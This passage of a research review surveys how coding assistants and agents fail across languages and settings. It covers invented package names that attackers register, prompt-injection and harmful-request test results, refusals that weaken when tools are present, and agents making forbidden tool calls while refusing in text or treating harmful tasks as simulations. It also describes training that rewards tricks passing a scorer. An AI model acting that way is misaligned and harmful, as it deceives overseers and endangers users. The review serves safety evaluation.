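The natural language of a request can also change the generated program. *Large Language Models for Code Generation from Multilingual Prompts* (Afrin, Midolo and colleagues, 2026) used 460 tasks, half in Python and half in Java. Native speakers corrected machine translations of the tasks into Chinese, Hindi, Spanish and Italian. GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all from 2024, answered each request ten times, producing 69,000 programs.

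With Chinese requests, 30% to 31% of the Python programs passed their tests, compared with 23% to 27% with English requests. This advantage was not consistent in a second benchmark with longer Python tasks. The largest drop from English was in Java, where Claude passed 37.1% of the tests with English requests and 17.9% with Hindi ones.

The study provides much less evidence about security. Afrin and colleagues ran automatic checkers on the programs and found more style problems in those generated from non-English requests, but no consistent rise in serious errors. Only one category of warning dealt directly with security, and the researchers did not test the programs by attacking them. For Java, one of the main checkers could examine only programs that compiled, which excluded two-thirds of Claude's answers to Hindi requests.

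The language of a request could still plausibly lead to a security flaw. In one task, the English request produced a program that checked whether certain files and folders existed, while the Chinese request produced one that checked a file's contents. If one of those checks were needed to protect the system, the program produced from the other language's request would lack it.

### Packages that do not exist

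Most programs rely on *packages*, bundles of code that other people publish in public registries. The main registries are PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. A model generates package names the same way it generates other text, so it can produce a name that fits the usual pattern but belongs to no package. It may also tell the user to install "skimage" when the package is called scikit-image, because Python programs load that package under the name "skimage".

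Anyone with an email address can publish on either registry, and neither reviews first uploads. An attacker who registers a package name invented by a model can run code on the computer of anyone who follows the model's suggestion, or on a computer where an agent installs packages by itself. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) credits Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation with naming this attack *slopsquatting*.

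Spracklen and colleagues made the first large measurement of how often models name packages that do not exist, using 576,000 code samples generated by 16 models from 2023 and 2024. On average, 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models and 21.7% of those named by open models did not exist. The rate was higher for JavaScript than for Python. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) sent the same requests to five newer models in April 2026 and checked the names against the live package registries. The table gives the percentage of named packages that did not exist when the model named them.

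| Model | Python | JavaScript | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.38 | 2.04 | 3.63 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.13 | 1.67 | 4.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.64 | 2.74 | 4.77 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.51 | 2.93 | 4.80 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.95 | 2.67 | 5.02 |

Every model now does worse in Python than in JavaScript. Churilov suggests that Python's less regular naming allows more plausible wrong names, but did not test this. DeepSeek's model, the only open one, is no longer an outlier, but smaller open models may still do much worse.

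The improvement over the commercial models of 2024 is doubtful. Earlier versions of Churilov's paper used the same lists of valid names as Spracklen and colleagues and reported rates of 4.6% to 6.1%, compared with the old average of 5.2%. The new checks lowered the rates by about a fifth, mainly because they no longer count correct import names as invented. The older study probably contains similar errors, so the fairest comparison uses the rates based on the same lists, which show little change.

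*Names Can Hurt* (2026) tested coding models that run on a user's own computer and flagged 179 of 823 package names, or 21.7%. Half of the flagged names were missing from PyPI, so the models had invented about 11% of all the names. The other half existed but had suspicious descriptions or histories. Spracklen and colleagues also reported 21.7% for open models, but the two figures measure different things.

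All five models Churilov tested invented the same 104 package names, and an attacker who registered one could reach users of several companies' products. Attackers cannot register some of these names because the registries block them or another organisation controls them. Of the 2,282 invented names in the study, people registered 25 within about six months. One of those packages contained malware, which npm removed. Researchers may have reserved some of the others, and Churilov did not inspect most of their contents. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had previously hosted malware. These cases confirm that attackers use names that models suggest, but not that a model's suggestion led anyone to install the malware.

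### Checks before the code runs

The simplest defence against invented packages is to look each name up in the registry before installing it. This stops working once an attacker registers the name. In *Names Can Hurt*, half the flagged names would have passed this check. An *allow-list*, which permits only packages that somebody has approved, also blocks newly registered names. However, it takes work to maintain and doesn't prevent insecure code that uses approved packages.

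Current documentation can help with both problems, since it gives the model correct package names and safe functions to copy. Santos de Moura and colleagues recommend putting safe functions in the prompt, though they did not test the effect. Chang and colleagues took a similar approach, adding reports on flaws in comparable code to the request. On 67 samples, this reduced insecure translations by about a third for both GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3. A general instruction to write secure code reduced them by 25% for GPT-4o mini and 11% for DeepSeek-V3. The baseline failure rate was 100%, which suggests that the researchers chose samples the models had already got wrong. Any change to the request might have fixed some of these samples.

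*Static analysis* tools look for known insecure patterns without running the program. On 60 Python translations, Chang and colleagues found that CodeQL, a widely used tool, caught 29% of the flaws, and 78% of its warnings were correct. Bandit caught 67%, but only half its warnings were correct. An LLM judge caught 76%, and 83% of its warnings were correct. A clean report from any of these tools is therefore weak evidence that a program is secure. Someone would probably have to write rules for the ministry's scripting language before static analysis tools could check it.

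Tests that attack the running program give stronger evidence, but only about the attacks they include. Developers need to run them in every language they use, and again whenever they change models. If the bank tested its signed-token code only in Python, it could see a failure rate near 4% and then release Go programs that fail most of the time.

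## AI agents in unfamiliar tools and environments

An agent can carry out a harmful request itself, whereas a chatbot only gives an answer that somebody still has to act on. *The Hidden Dangers of Browsing AI Agents* (2025) describes how an agent works on the web. The agent observes a page, decides on a step, clicks or types, receives the changed page, and repeats this until the task is complete.

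An agent can cause harm through a series of steps that are each harmless on their own. If the public office connects its assistant to its case files and email, the assistant will have good reasons to open files and send messages. But if it opens a citizen's tax file and then emails it to a stranger, a check that looks at one step at a time could miss the leak. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) cites an experiment in which attacks built from individually harmless steps succeeded over 90% of the time.

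Small error rates add up over the steps of a task, as they do over many queries. If an agent has a 1% chance of making a harmful mistake at each of 50 independent steps, it has a 39.5% chance of making at least one. Real steps are not independent, since one wrong file can lead to several wrong emails, and an agent sometimes catches its own mistake. At any step, the agent may also read text from a stranger or install a package whose name the model invented. Developers' practice environments mostly imitate widely used products, so an office's own records system is probably new to the agent.

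### Whether refusals carry over from chat

In a well-known early study from 2024, Kumar and colleagues tested a browser agent built on GPT-4o. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) reports that harmful requests succeeded 12% of the time in chat and 74% of the time with the agent. Cartagena and Teixeira cite a higher figure from the same work, 98 of 100 requests, but people had rewritten those requests, so that figure combines the effect of using an agent with the effect of better wording.

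*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) reports a more careful comparison on eight open models. The researchers took harmful tasks from AgentHarm, a public test for agents, and kept the wording of each request while changing the instructions around it. The table gives the percentage of requests refused. In the middle column, the models could see the tools but were told to reply in words.

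| Model | Chat, no tools | Tools visible | Told to use the tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1 | 55.1 | 9.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8 | 81.1 | 29.5 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 72.5 | 64.2 | 45.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.1 | 78.7 | 53.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.2 | 71.5 | 60.7 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5 | 85.7 | 67.3 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5 | 87.1 | 78.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8 | 88.9 | 79.4 |

Instructions that encouraged tool use made little difference to refusals when no tools were present. Showing the models the tools reduced refusals in all eight, and telling them to use the tools reduced refusals further. The real drop may be larger, because when tools were present, a model that wrote out harmful instructions without making the relevant tool call would have counted as refusing.

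Harmful requests remained easy to tell from harmless ones in the models' internal activity, but with tools present, the models refused only when the signal of harm was much stronger. Researchers found a similar pattern for low-resource languages, so tools and such languages can apparently weaken refusal in a similar way.

*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models only on requests that each model had refused in chat. Once tools were available, 10% to 52% of these requests led to an unsafe tool call. The study also reworded the requests to mention the tools, so wording may account for some of these calls. Restoring the internal refusal signal to its level in chat prevented between 13% and 90% of the unsafe calls, depending on the model, mostly by stopping the model from using tools at all.

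An agent can seem safe because it rarely does anything. Command R, the model with the 10% rate, called a tool for only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. In February 2026, Cartagena and Teixeira found the same problem in six leading models. They gave each model simulated tools from six fields, such as finance and education. The table shows the percentage of runs with harmful requests in which each model made no forbidden call.

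| Model | Ordinary instructions | Safety reminder added | Encouragement to use tools added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80 | 95 | 74 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33 | 57 | 24 |
| GPT-5.2 | 31 | 73 | 16 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30 | 64 | 25 |
| GLM-4.7 | 23 | 60 | 15 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21 | 38 | 50 |

With ordinary instructions, Claude made no tool calls in 74% of runs. In runs with at least one call, each of the six models avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time. DeepSeek's odd improvement in the last column also came mostly from making fewer calls. A product whose users need it to act would lose much of the protection that comes from making few calls.

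A model can refuse a request in writing and still make a forbidden tool call. When GPT-5.2 was encouraged to use its tools, 211 of its 266 written refusals came with a forbidden call. Cartagena and Teixeira scored only the final message, so the model may have opened a file first, then recognised the problem and refused to pass the contents on. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) rules out that explanation for smaller open models by looking at single turns, where 33.6% of the harmful tool calls came with a genuine refusal.

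### The public institutes' tests in nine languages

All these experiments were in English. Public AI institutes from eight countries and the European Commission tested agents in English and eight other languages. They first published the results in July 2025, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *International Joint Testing Exercise* (2026) also reports them. They aimed to improve testing methods rather than to rank models, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), and the models remain anonymous.

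The strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information used 156 tasks per language. In 93 of them, the user openly asked for something harmful. In another 38, the request was harmless but a tool returned hidden instructions from an attacker. The remaining 25 were harmless requests that a careless agent could handle unsafely. An agent passed by refusing the harmful requests and completing the others safely. Model A was a large closed model, and Model B was a smaller open one. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model passed, as judged by people.

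| Language | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| English | 57 | 24 |
| French | 51 | 35 |
| Swahili | 51 | 20 |
| Hindi | 48 | 26 |
| Farsi | 47 | 21 |
| Korean | 40 | 20 |

Scores in Telugu were lower still, about 25 points below English for Model A and 10 for Model B. With 156 tasks, chance can move a score near 50% by about eight points either way, so it could explain Model A's gap between English and French, but probably not its gap between English and Telugu. Even the English scores were far below those in the institutes' earlier exercise with chat requests. The two exercises used different models and tasks, so this is only weak evidence that agents are less safe than chatbots.

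The Korean team also compared results on the same tasks in English and Korean. Of 112 runs that passed in English, 50 failed in Korean, while only nine of the 127 that failed in English passed in Korean. This is a bypass rate of 45% if harmless tasks that the agent failed are also counted. Random variation between runs of the same model should produce roughly as many changes in each direction, so it cannot explain this result. Annotators may have been stricter in Korean, which could explain some of the difference.

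Agents sometimes attempted harmful tasks but lacked the ability to finish them, which hid some of the danger. In the Telugu fraud tasks, Model A began but did not finish the harmful activity 36% of the time, compared with 14% in English. The Canadian team saw the same pattern in Farsi and expects models to become less safe in Farsi as their ability in it improves. Translated tools also caused failures, because an agent sometimes converted a person's name back into Latin letters and the tool then found no match.

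The Canadian team suggests putting a safety filter in front of the agent, because a small filter flagged 99% of the Telugu fraud prompts and 96.5% of the leakage prompts. But the user's request was harmless in 50 of the 79 leakage tasks. If the team ran the filter on all 79, it flagged nearly all of these harmless requests too, and the office could not use it.

The cybersecurity strand varied the test conditions rather than the language. The EU's AI Office was one of three bodies that ran it, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). Two open models tried to find hidden strings in practice systems. One succeeded in 67.5% of attempts on a test called Intercode and 10.5% on a harder one called Cybench, and the other succeeded in 56.5% and 8.2%. Faults in the environment, such as missing files and failed connections, turned up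 in 13% of one model's failed attempts on Intercode and 40% of the other's. One task referred to a file that did not exist. A low score in an unfamiliar environment may therefore reflect faults in the environment more than the model's ability.

### Foreign-language requests in an English environment

The institutes translated both the requests and parts of the tools, so either could have caused the failures. *MAPS* (Hofman, Brokman and colleagues, 2025) translated the requests in 805 tasks from four established tests into eleven languages, but left the websites, documents and code in English. An agent would face the same mix of languages when helping a Swahili-speaking customer whose bank runs English software, although *MAPS* did not test Swahili.

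The language made almost no difference on maths problems and software repair, where average scores fell by about one point or less. It did affect results on the other two tests, which covered research questions that require browsing and attacks on agents.

| Test | English | Average of the other languages | Same requests translated back into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research questions answered correctly | 47.4% | 35.8% | 42.0% |
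| Attacks that succeeded | 32.7% | 47.3% | 40.4% |

Hofman and colleagues link the losses to the share of ordinary language in the input, since maths and software tasks consist largely of symbols and code, which are not translated. Four tests are too few to rule out other differences between the tasks as the cause. However, the agent that lost 12 points on the research questions lost almost nothing on maths, which supports their explanation. The pattern also held when all four tests used the same model, GPT-5-mini.

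Translating the requests back into English recovered about half of each loss. Bad translations may account for some of the rest. Native speakers checked a quarter of the tasks and judged 5.8% of those translations impossible to answer reliably. If those tasks were otherwise typical, they would lower the score on the research questions by about 2.7 points (5.8% of 47.4). Translating back into English also adds errors.

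The attack result is harder to interpret because Hofman and colleagues give conflicting accounts of the hostile text. They say in one place that they left it untranslated, and in another that direct translations of it were enough to get past the agents' safeguards. If it was untranslated, the result would mean that English attacks work better when the task is in another language, whereas if it was translated, the result would mean that attacks in other languages work better. A developer would need different defences for each. None of the eleven languages is among the rarest, and an environment fully in the local language could cause additional failures.

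### Why one injection result does not cover another environment

Prompt injection reaches a coding agent through a software project or its documentation, a browser agent through a web page, and an agent that controls a whole computer through almost anything on the screen. The surrounding text, the format of the instructions and the tools an attacker can misuse also differ between these settings. Even a very low attack success rate in coding is therefore weak evidence that an agent will resist attacks while browsing.

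The institutes' exercise is a small example. Its 13 injection tasks on fraud came from the public test AgentDojo, and its 25 on leaks came from InjecAgent, another public test, which hides its instructions differently. The table gives the percentage of tasks in which the agent resisted the injection and still did its job.

| Language | Model A, fraud | Model A, leaks | Model B, fraud | Model B, leaks |
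|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 31 | 84 | 15 | 4 |
| Japanese | 23 | 76 | 15 | 12 |
| Mandarin | 8 | 56 | 8 | 20 |
| Swahili | 100 | 68 | 0 | 48 |

A developer who tested Model A only on the English leak tasks would have judged it much more favorably than one who used the fraud tasks. The ranking of languages was also inconsistent. Model A did worse in Mandarin than in English on both sets, but it passed all the fraud tasks in Swahili. In Korean, neither model refused an injected instruction.

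Each of the 13 tasks accounts for about eight percentage points of the score. The Japanese and Australian teams report English scores of 15% and 23% for Model B on the fraud tasks, a difference of one task. Agents often copied an injected instruction as ordinary text instead of following it, perhaps because the injections were unrealistic. Both models resisted injections better in Farsi than in English, and the Canadian team suspects this is because they followed Farsi instructions less well. If so, the advantage will shrink as the models improve.

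How agents respond to direct requests from users also depends on the environment. In the experiment by Cartagena and Teixeira, Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided forbidden calls in 98% of runs with personnel tools and 49% with tools for managing computer systems. The average rate across the six models ranged from 20% in education to 56% in personnel. Tests in another field therefore don't show how reliably an agent will avoid forbidden calls at a bank.

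### What practice environments may teach

A practice environment consists of a task, some tools and a scorer that decides whether the agent succeeded. Suppose an agent can solve 60% of its practice tasks, and in 10% of tasks a trick passes the scorer without solving the problem. An agent that uses the trick wherever it works and solves 60% of the remaining tasks scores 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.60 = 64% rather than 60%, so training favours the trick.

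Underspecification makes it hard to predict whether the habit will spread to new tasks. An agent that has learned to do the task behaves the same as one that has learned to satisfy the scorer wherever the scorer is right. The two may behave very differently in the ministry's records system, where a payment can look complete on the screen but still lack an officer's approval.

It seems easy for an agent to score well on safety without behaving safely. In the institutes' exercise, two LLM judges disagreed with people on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the judge and the language, and were usually too lenient. One judge noted that an agent had started a harmful task but still labelled the outcome an outright refusal. Training agents with that judge would reward them for starting harmful tasks and ending with a refusal. Such training would produce written refusals alongside harmful tool calls,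 but so would safety training that covers only text, and the experiments above do not separate the two causes.

Some agents also treated harmful tasks as exercises. The International Network counted at least two such cases for Model A in English and five for Model B. In one, an agent invented a false identity and used it to submit an official application, while advising that such simulations be used responsibly. The agent was right that the tools were simulated. But habitually assuming this would be dangerous in an unfamiliar system that looks like a test, and an attacker could try to make a real system look like one.

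*Before Retrieval Begins* reports a more controlled test of how a trained habit spreads. The researchers trained small models on 80 plain-text refusals and 80 ordinary answers, without tools, then gave them a tool and tested them on 296 new harmful requests. Llama-3.2-3B made fewer harmful calls, but its call rate on harmless requests also fell, to 80.7%. Granite-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B stopped calling the tool for harmless requests, and Qwen2.5-7B produced repeated fragments of tool calls. Other models kept making 95% to 99% of their calls on harmless requests. Refusal training in chat can therefore reduce tool use even on harmless requests, or break it altogether. The training sets were tiny, and developers' own training may work better.

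These results are a reason to train models to refuse harmful requests in many different tool environments, rather than rely on refusals learned in chat to carry over. It is less certain that variety alone would help, because skills already seem to adapt well. In the cybersecurity strand, the institutes removed one of the agents' main tools but left it in the instructions. The agents usually found another way to do the work, and success fell only slightly, although on Intercode one model used 13 times as much text and the other 120 times as much. More environments that reward only finished tasks could therefore improve agents' skills without improving their refusals, the mismatch Wei and colleagues described for language. To improve safety, the environments would also need harmful requests, hidden instructions and actions that require approval, along with scorers that check each step.

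Developers cannot include every ministry's software in their training environments, however varied those environments are. Taking away one of an agent's tools does not take away its ability to do what the tool did, so the ministry has to enforce permissions in the records system itself. Cartagena and Teixeira tested rules outside the model that blocked forbidden calls and removed personal data from the tools' output. The models attempted forbidden calls about as often as before, but the share of runs that leaked personal data fell by 6 to 31 percentage points.

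## Tests in hospitals, courts and public offices

Two institutions can use the same language and software and still need different answers from a model. They keep records differently and use different abbreviations. They are subject to different laws, let different people authorise an action, and treat different facts as confidential.

A test that counts only correct answers can miss security failures in a public office. For example, a member of the public might ask an assistant for a named person's home address. At a land registry whose register is open to everyone, the assistant should look up the address and give it, and an old address would be a wrong answer. At a tax office, giving the person's current address would breach confidentiality, but the test would still count the answer as correct.

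### A sepsis predictor in other hospitals

A formula for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, performed worse at a new site than its developer had reported. It is not a language model, but it is a well-documented precedent in medicine. Epic Systems, which sells medical records software, offered the formula to hospitals, and hundreds in the United States used it to score each patient's risk. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the formula on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63.

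The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67%), according to *Widely used sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought*, a summary by NHLBI, the American research institute that supported the study. The model also raised alerts for 18% of all patients. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, according to the trade publication Fierce Healthcare.

Much of the disagreement came from the definition of sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic counted the cases hospitals had billed as sepsis and dated each one from the moment a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well on that test by using signs that a doctor already suspects sepsis. The Michigan researchers used clinical criteria and removed scores from patients whom the model flagged only after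 a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition. The fall from about 0.8 to 0.63 therefore reflects both a new hospital and a stricter test. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that other outside evaluations ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

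In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model that each hospital can tune on its own records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the tuned version at four American health systems. It beat the first version at all four. The table also gives the alert threshold, on a scale from 0 to 100, that would catch 60% of cases at each site.

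| Health system | AUC | Threshold | Flagged patients who developed sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases, much as a refusal threshold set in English can miss harmful requests in Swahili. The figures leave out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour before a blood count was available. They were 30% of Michigan's cases, so even the right threshold would have caught at most about 42% of all sepsis cases there.

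### Moving a language model to a second hospital

Language models also tend to lose accuracy when they move between hospitals, though by widely varying amounts. One common task is to assign standard diagnosis codes to a patient's notes. *Evaluating real-world deployment of an HL7-CDA-aligned LLM for ICD-10-CM coding* tested a version of BioMistral, a medical language model, in live use at one hospital and then on old records from another, where staff wrote notes in a different style and filled in different sections. Its F1 score was 0.764 at the first hospital and 0.626 at the second. Coding errors can also affect other systems that use the codes. Epic's first sepsis model, for example, relied on billing codes to decide who had sepsis.

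*Comorbidity Classification from Clinical Free-Text using Large Language Models* reports a much smaller drop in performance. Researchers trained a 24-billion-parameter model to find patients' other illnesses in records from a sleep clinic in Bern. Staff there often list risk factors together in one section instead of as separate diagnoses, so the model could have learned to depend on that habit. Its F1 score fell only from 0.92 to 0.88 when it was tested on 250 discharge summaries from an American hospital.

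A model can score lower at a second site because the task is harder there, so a lower score does not prove that the model depended on the first site. *Mapping Clinical Intent in Internet Hospitals* trained a model to sort one Chinese hospital's patient messages into eight categories, then applied it to messages from a national website. The model's F1 score fell by 9.8 percentage points, but the scores of two language models not trained on the hospital's messages fell by about 20 points. Training on those messages could not have caused the larger drops, so the website's messages were probably harder to sort or fitted the categories less well. That could also explain some or all of the trained model's drop. Researchers could check by training a second model on the website's messages and testing both models at both sites.

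### Medical advice in local languages

For well-supported languages, the gap in medical ability may be small. *Consistent performance of large language models in rare disease diagnosis* tested GPT-4o and the medical model Meditron3 on 4,917 cases in ten languages and found similar performance in all ten. Each language makes up about 1% or more of Common Crawl's archive.

*Language-dependent diagnostic safety of medical AI systems*, a preprint, tested models on four clinical tasks in two higher-resource languages, English and Chinese, and three lower-resource ones, Malay, Thai and Persian. Accuracy in diagnosing glaucoma fell from 50.7% in the higher-resource languages to 32.7% in the lower-resource ones, and the share of measurements that models extracted from intensive care records fell from 100% to 48.5%. One very large model, Qwen3 VL 235B, declined less. The models' confidence poorly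 distinguished wrong answers from right ones, with an AUC of 0.41 to 0.66.

The same researchers had physicians review 150 records that the models produced from 50 dialogues. The physicians edited nearly every record. The average correction score was 59.0% for records that went through Thai and 50.7% for those that went through English, so most of the editing would have been necessary in English too.

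In this study, translating into a language the model handles better and then back consistently restored performance, but this requires a translator that can handle medical vocabulary. *Viability of Machine Translation for Healthcare in Low-Resourced Languages* (Nigatu, Mehandru and colleagues, 2025) tested Google Translate, a translation system rather than a chatbot, on 500 medical sentences each in Amharic and Tigrinya. Native speakers rated the translations, and a physician who speaks both languages checked the ratings.

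In Tigrinya, the system consistently translated "antibiotic" as "insecticide". According to one discharge note, the patient had therefore received intravenous insecticide and was going home with more to take by mouth. The system also translated "smallpox" as "syphilis", "gonorrhoea" as "diabetes" and "fever" as "coughing". In Amharic, it translated a plan to wean a patient off a drug as a plan to cut off breasts, and it dropped the name of a medicine from a prescription but kept the dose.

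Across both languages, 46.6% of the sentences addressed to patients and 38.5% of those giving general health information lost some of their meaning. These rates probably overstate the problem in ordinary use, because the researchers included sentences that changed a lot when translated into the target language and back, and chose sentences partly by how many medical terms they contained. The patient notes came from a hospital in Boston, so they reflect American phrasing.

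The researchers tried two fixes that leave the translation system unchanged. One had a language model rewrite the English sentence in simpler words, and the other translated through Arabic, which is related to both Amharic and Tigrinya. For patient notes, rewriting cut the rate of high-risk errors in Amharic by 3.6 percentage points, and going through Arabic cut it in Tigrinya by 6.8 points. With either fix, the system still translated "antibiotic" as "insecticide" because it did not have the right word. A clinician who checks the result by translating it back into English could miss this error if the system turns the wrong word back into "antibiotic".

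Evidence on chatbots in these languages is weaker. Jue, a physician at Harborview Medical Center in Seattle, had the hospital's translators review machine translations without seeing the English originals. Both ChatGPT and Google Translate produced nonsense phrases and invented words in Amharic, Tigrinya and Somali. The experiment was small, but errors like these could put a patient at risk even without an attacker.

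### An assistant in Kenyan clinics

The strongest evidence that a model can work well far from its training population comes from Penda Health, a private network of clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see clinical officers, who have three years of training and an internship. Penda built an assistant for these officers called AI Consult, which uses OpenAI's GPT-4o. It reads an officer's notes and gives feedback on the diagnosis and treatment, and the officer decides what to do.

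In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had physicians review 1,469 records from the system's first version, which officers used in 2024. The model misread local records in rare cases. It took "FGC", which the notes used for "fair general condition", to mean female genital circumcision. It also flagged an oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, although that is normal at Nairobi's altitude. Its advice fitted local guidelines in 99% of cases.

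Potentially harmful advice appeared in 115 responses (7.8%), most often an unsuitable medicine or a missed diagnosis. Officers adopted at least part of this advice in 67 cases. In 118 cases, the tool helped reduce a risk already in the officer's notes. Follow-up found no patients harmed by the advice.

The second version checks notes automatically and shows a green, yellow or red signal. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits with and without it. Physicians who read the notes found that officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. When GPT-4.1 graded the same visits, the drop in treatment errors was larger, at 22%. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the group with the tool said they were not feeling better, against 4.3% in the other group, a difference that chance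 could explain. OpenAI was a partner in the study, and seven of the 18 authors worked there.

The Gates Foundation funded a later randomised trial, and PATH, a global health non-profit, sponsored it. Some of its authors work for Penda, but none lists OpenAI as an employer. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, such as a return visit with unresolved symptoms, a missed diagnosis or a death.

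Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes this as a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. The raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool, so the decrease appears only after the adjustment.

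The researchers planned the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, so it could easily miss a modest benefit. Bilal Mateen, one of its authors, estimates that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. Six Kenyan family physicians who reviewed the notes judged care appropriate more often with the tool, and the odds of a better rating rose by about 70% for both diagnoses and treatment plans. They also reviewed 1,000 of the tool's red alerts and rated 4.2% of them unsafe or inappropriate to some degree.

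These results count against the view that a model trained mostly on text from rich countries will fail in a Kenyan clinic. They are weaker evidence that one would succeed there without help, because Penda had put Kenyan guidelines and its own protocols into the model's instructions and adjusted the alerts with its clinicians over many rounds. Penda already audits its clinics and has an unusually good records system. The notes also seem to have been in English, judging by the abbreviations, so the studies mainly tested a new institution and not a new language.

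Other health systems can at least begin by testing models on local questions. For *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (2026), Rutunda, Williams and colleagues collected 5,609 questions from 101 community health workers in Rwanda and compared five models' answers with those of local clinicians.

### Law and asylum

In law, a model can make a mistake by inventing a rule or by using a real one where it doesn't apply. In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) made an early study of legal hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements about the law, and published their data so that others could test later models. An invented court case is fairly easy to catch, because a lawyer can look it up and find nothing.

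A misplaced rule, one that is real but belongs to another country, is harder to catch than an invented one. Suppose a customer has 14 days to cancel a contract in one country and seven in another, and a model trained mostly on the first country's law tells a customer in the second that they have 14. The model cites a real statute that does allow 14 days, so checking the citation would not reveal the mistake, and the customer would discover it only after the seven days had passed. To measure such errors, researchers would need to keep the facts of a case the same, change only the country, and count invented and misplaced rules separately for each country.

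Public offices can also make mistakes because of models they do not run themselves. Asylum seekers who cannot get a human translator use machine translation for the many documents in their applications. Respond Crisis Translation's *Lost in AI mistranslation* reports that officials often reject such applications over "inconsistencies" that the translation created. The organisation works with asylum seekers and campaigns for better language services, and its report describes what staff see but does not measure an error rate. The mechanism is plausible, because if a system translates the same word differently in two documents, an official who reads only the translations may conclude that the applicant has changed their story.

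### Who may see what

While the tests so far concern wrong answers, security tests check whether a model gives correct information to someone who should not have it. Many institutions use *role-based access control*, where a person's role determines which records they may open. A nurse might be allowed to read the files of patients on her own ward, except those of colleagues, unless there is an emergency. Ordinary software applies such rules exactly as written, but a language model has to work out from text what they imply each time.

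*Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) uses database permissions and written access policies to test whether models answer people who are authorised and refuse those who are not. It also compares written instructions, a separate verification step and further training as ways to improve the models. The paper cites OrgAccess, an earlier benchmark of invented organisations, in which even GPT-4.1 struggled when several rules applied at once. Small errors add up over several rules, as they do over an agent's steps, so a model that is 95% accurate on each of five independent rules gets only 77% of decisions right.

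Refusing is sometimes the wrong response to a user who isn't allowed to see the whole record. A hospital's billing clerk, for example, needs to know that a patient had a blood test, but not that it was for HIV. A careless refusal, such as "the HIV result is confidential", can also leak the secret. *Contextual Candour* (2026) therefore trains models to adjust how much detail they give to what the user is authorised to know. In tests based on companies and clinics, this training substantially reduced leaks while keeping answers correct and useful. It worked better than instructions alone or ordinary training on examples.

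But those tests used synthetic and adapted data with the sensitive parts clearly marked, and LLM judges graded the answers. Real offices change their rules, make exceptions and mark their files inconsistently. OrgAccess has a similar limitation, as do the leakage tasks with simulated tools in the public institutes' exercise. These tests show whether a model can follow disclosure rules in general, but they are weak evidence about whether a tax office's assistant will follow that office's rules.

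A model also cannot check for itself who is typing. If a user claims to be a doctor, the records system has to confirm it before the model sees the file. Penda did part of this by tying access to the tool to each officer's login and removing names and identity numbers from notes before they reached GPT-4o. But during the trial, a configuration error in the records system gave some control-group officers access to AI Consult, which led to 45 recorded violations before staff corrected it.

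## Audits, usage data and developers' own reports

Over half of ChatGPT's active users now write mainly in a language other than English, most often Spanish, Portuguese or Arabic, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026). Among languages with at least a million users in June 2026, Uzbek, Kazakh and Burmese had the largest percentage increases in their share of users since July 2023. Burmese is also one of the languages in which Shah and colleagues found two models to be far more sycophantic than in high-resource languages.

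### Where use is growing

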